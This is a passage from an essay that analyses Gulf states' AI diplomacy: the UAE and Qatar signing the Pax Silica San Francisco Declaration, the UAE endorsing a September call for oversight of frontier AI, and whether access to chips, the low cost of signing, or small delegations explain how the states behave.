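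The UAE has backed this preference with money and senior officials. Besides the French campus and the Indian supercomputer, it is hosting a joint campus with the United States in Abu Dhabi, announced in 2025 and planned to reach five gigawatts. At the beginning of 2026 the UAE joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supplies needed to build AI, and that April the two countries' working group on AI met for the first time.

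In November 2026, the UAE and Qatar signed Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration with the United States and seven other countries. The participants want to keep hostile actors from stealing or acquiring sensitive AI technology, which could give them a military or intelligence advantage, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). They also agreed to protect data networks and energy infrastructure and to set up working groups on AI adoption and other subjects, News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports.

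The reported wording concerns who gets the technology, not severe harm that the models themselves might do, so it falls outside the definition of frontier-risk language. Qatar's signature is still notable because Qatar is on no summit list but signed an AI text that could help it get chips. However, one signature is weak evidence, and Qatar may never have been invited to sign the others.

The strongest evidence against the access explanation is again the September call for control. The UAE depends on American chips and companies, and Washington disliked international oversight. The day after the UAE signed, President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, Arab News reported. A government that cared only about access would have had good reason not to sign.

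Perhaps the Emiratis judged that Washington would not mind. Eight weeks later, Omran Sharaf, the UAE's assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, attended the signing in San Francisco. He works in the same ministry as the minister who signed the call for control, and the ministry evidently saw no conflict between the two texts. The September signatories had also promised not to widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, so access could be a government's reason for signing.

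Access to advanced chips conflicts with national control. To get the chips, the UAE accepts common security rules with the United States, which leaves it less freedom at home. Verification by an international institution would limit that freedom further. Saudi Arabia's talk of "sovereign capabilities" in New Delhi and the UAE's support for independent evaluation in September are therefore different policies, even though both countries want the same data centres.

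### The price of a signature

The September statement is no more binding than the summit texts. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the signatories did not set thresholds, create an agency or establish a compulsory testing regime. They want "mandatory" testing but do not promise a law requiring it.

Saudi Arabia and the UAE endorsed both the Seoul ministers' statement, which has passages on weapons and deceptive models, and the New Delhi Declaration, which does not contain the word "risk". The fact that signing demands little of a government explains this well. A government that signs anything reasonable and harmless would accept both texts, while one with firm views on frontier risk, in either direction, should have found one of them unsatisfactory.

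Signing still takes some effort, though, because officials have to read the text and get approval. It also matters who else signs. The United States, China, Britain and France were all missing from the September list, so the UAE could not say that it had simply joined everyone else. Saudi Arabia's absence from the Paris lists is also hard to explain this way, because a government that signs anything harmless should have signed that text.

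A government's later actions are a better test than its signature. Bahrain brought a specific danger and a proposal to the follow-up meeting, which is more than one would expect under this explanation. In the UAE, TII has no safety framework. If Emirati leaders want developers to have transparent safety protocols, they could start with TII, without waiting for the UN or anyone else to agree.

### Silence and small delegations

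All four explanations treat silence as a choice, but a small state may not have had a choice. Negotiating a text takes people who understand the subject, time to clear comments with the capital, and some hope that the host will listen. A country with two overworked diplomats assigned to the subject might be quite worried about loss of control and still say nothing about it. This is a good objection for Kuwait and for Oman, which first appeared at a summit in 2026.

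This explanation is less convincing for the two Gulf states that have signed the most. Saudi Arabia has SDAIA, and the UAE has a minister for AI, an AI university and TII. The Saudi delegation in Geneva included Alghamdi and the communications minister, along with the kingdom's ambassador to the UN there and Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, a member of the UN's advisory body on AI. The delegation had enough expertise to draft a sentence about biological weapons.

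Having experts doesn't give a country influence, however. Governments commented on the drafts in private, so a Saudi or Emirati suggestion could have failed without any public record. Public speeches are a fairer test, since a minister can mention a danger without anyone's permission, but the records of them are incomplete. The United Nations' *Security Council*, a page on an open debate about AI, lists the Saudi deputy foreign minister Abdulrahman Al-Rassi among the speakers, but the list doesn't show what he said.

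Bahrain is the best reason to doubt that a state's size explains much. It is one of the smallest Gulf states and has no known role in any summit text, yet it has spent two years asking the UN for a treaty on AI. A small foreign ministry can evidently sustain such an effort when it cares enough about the subject.
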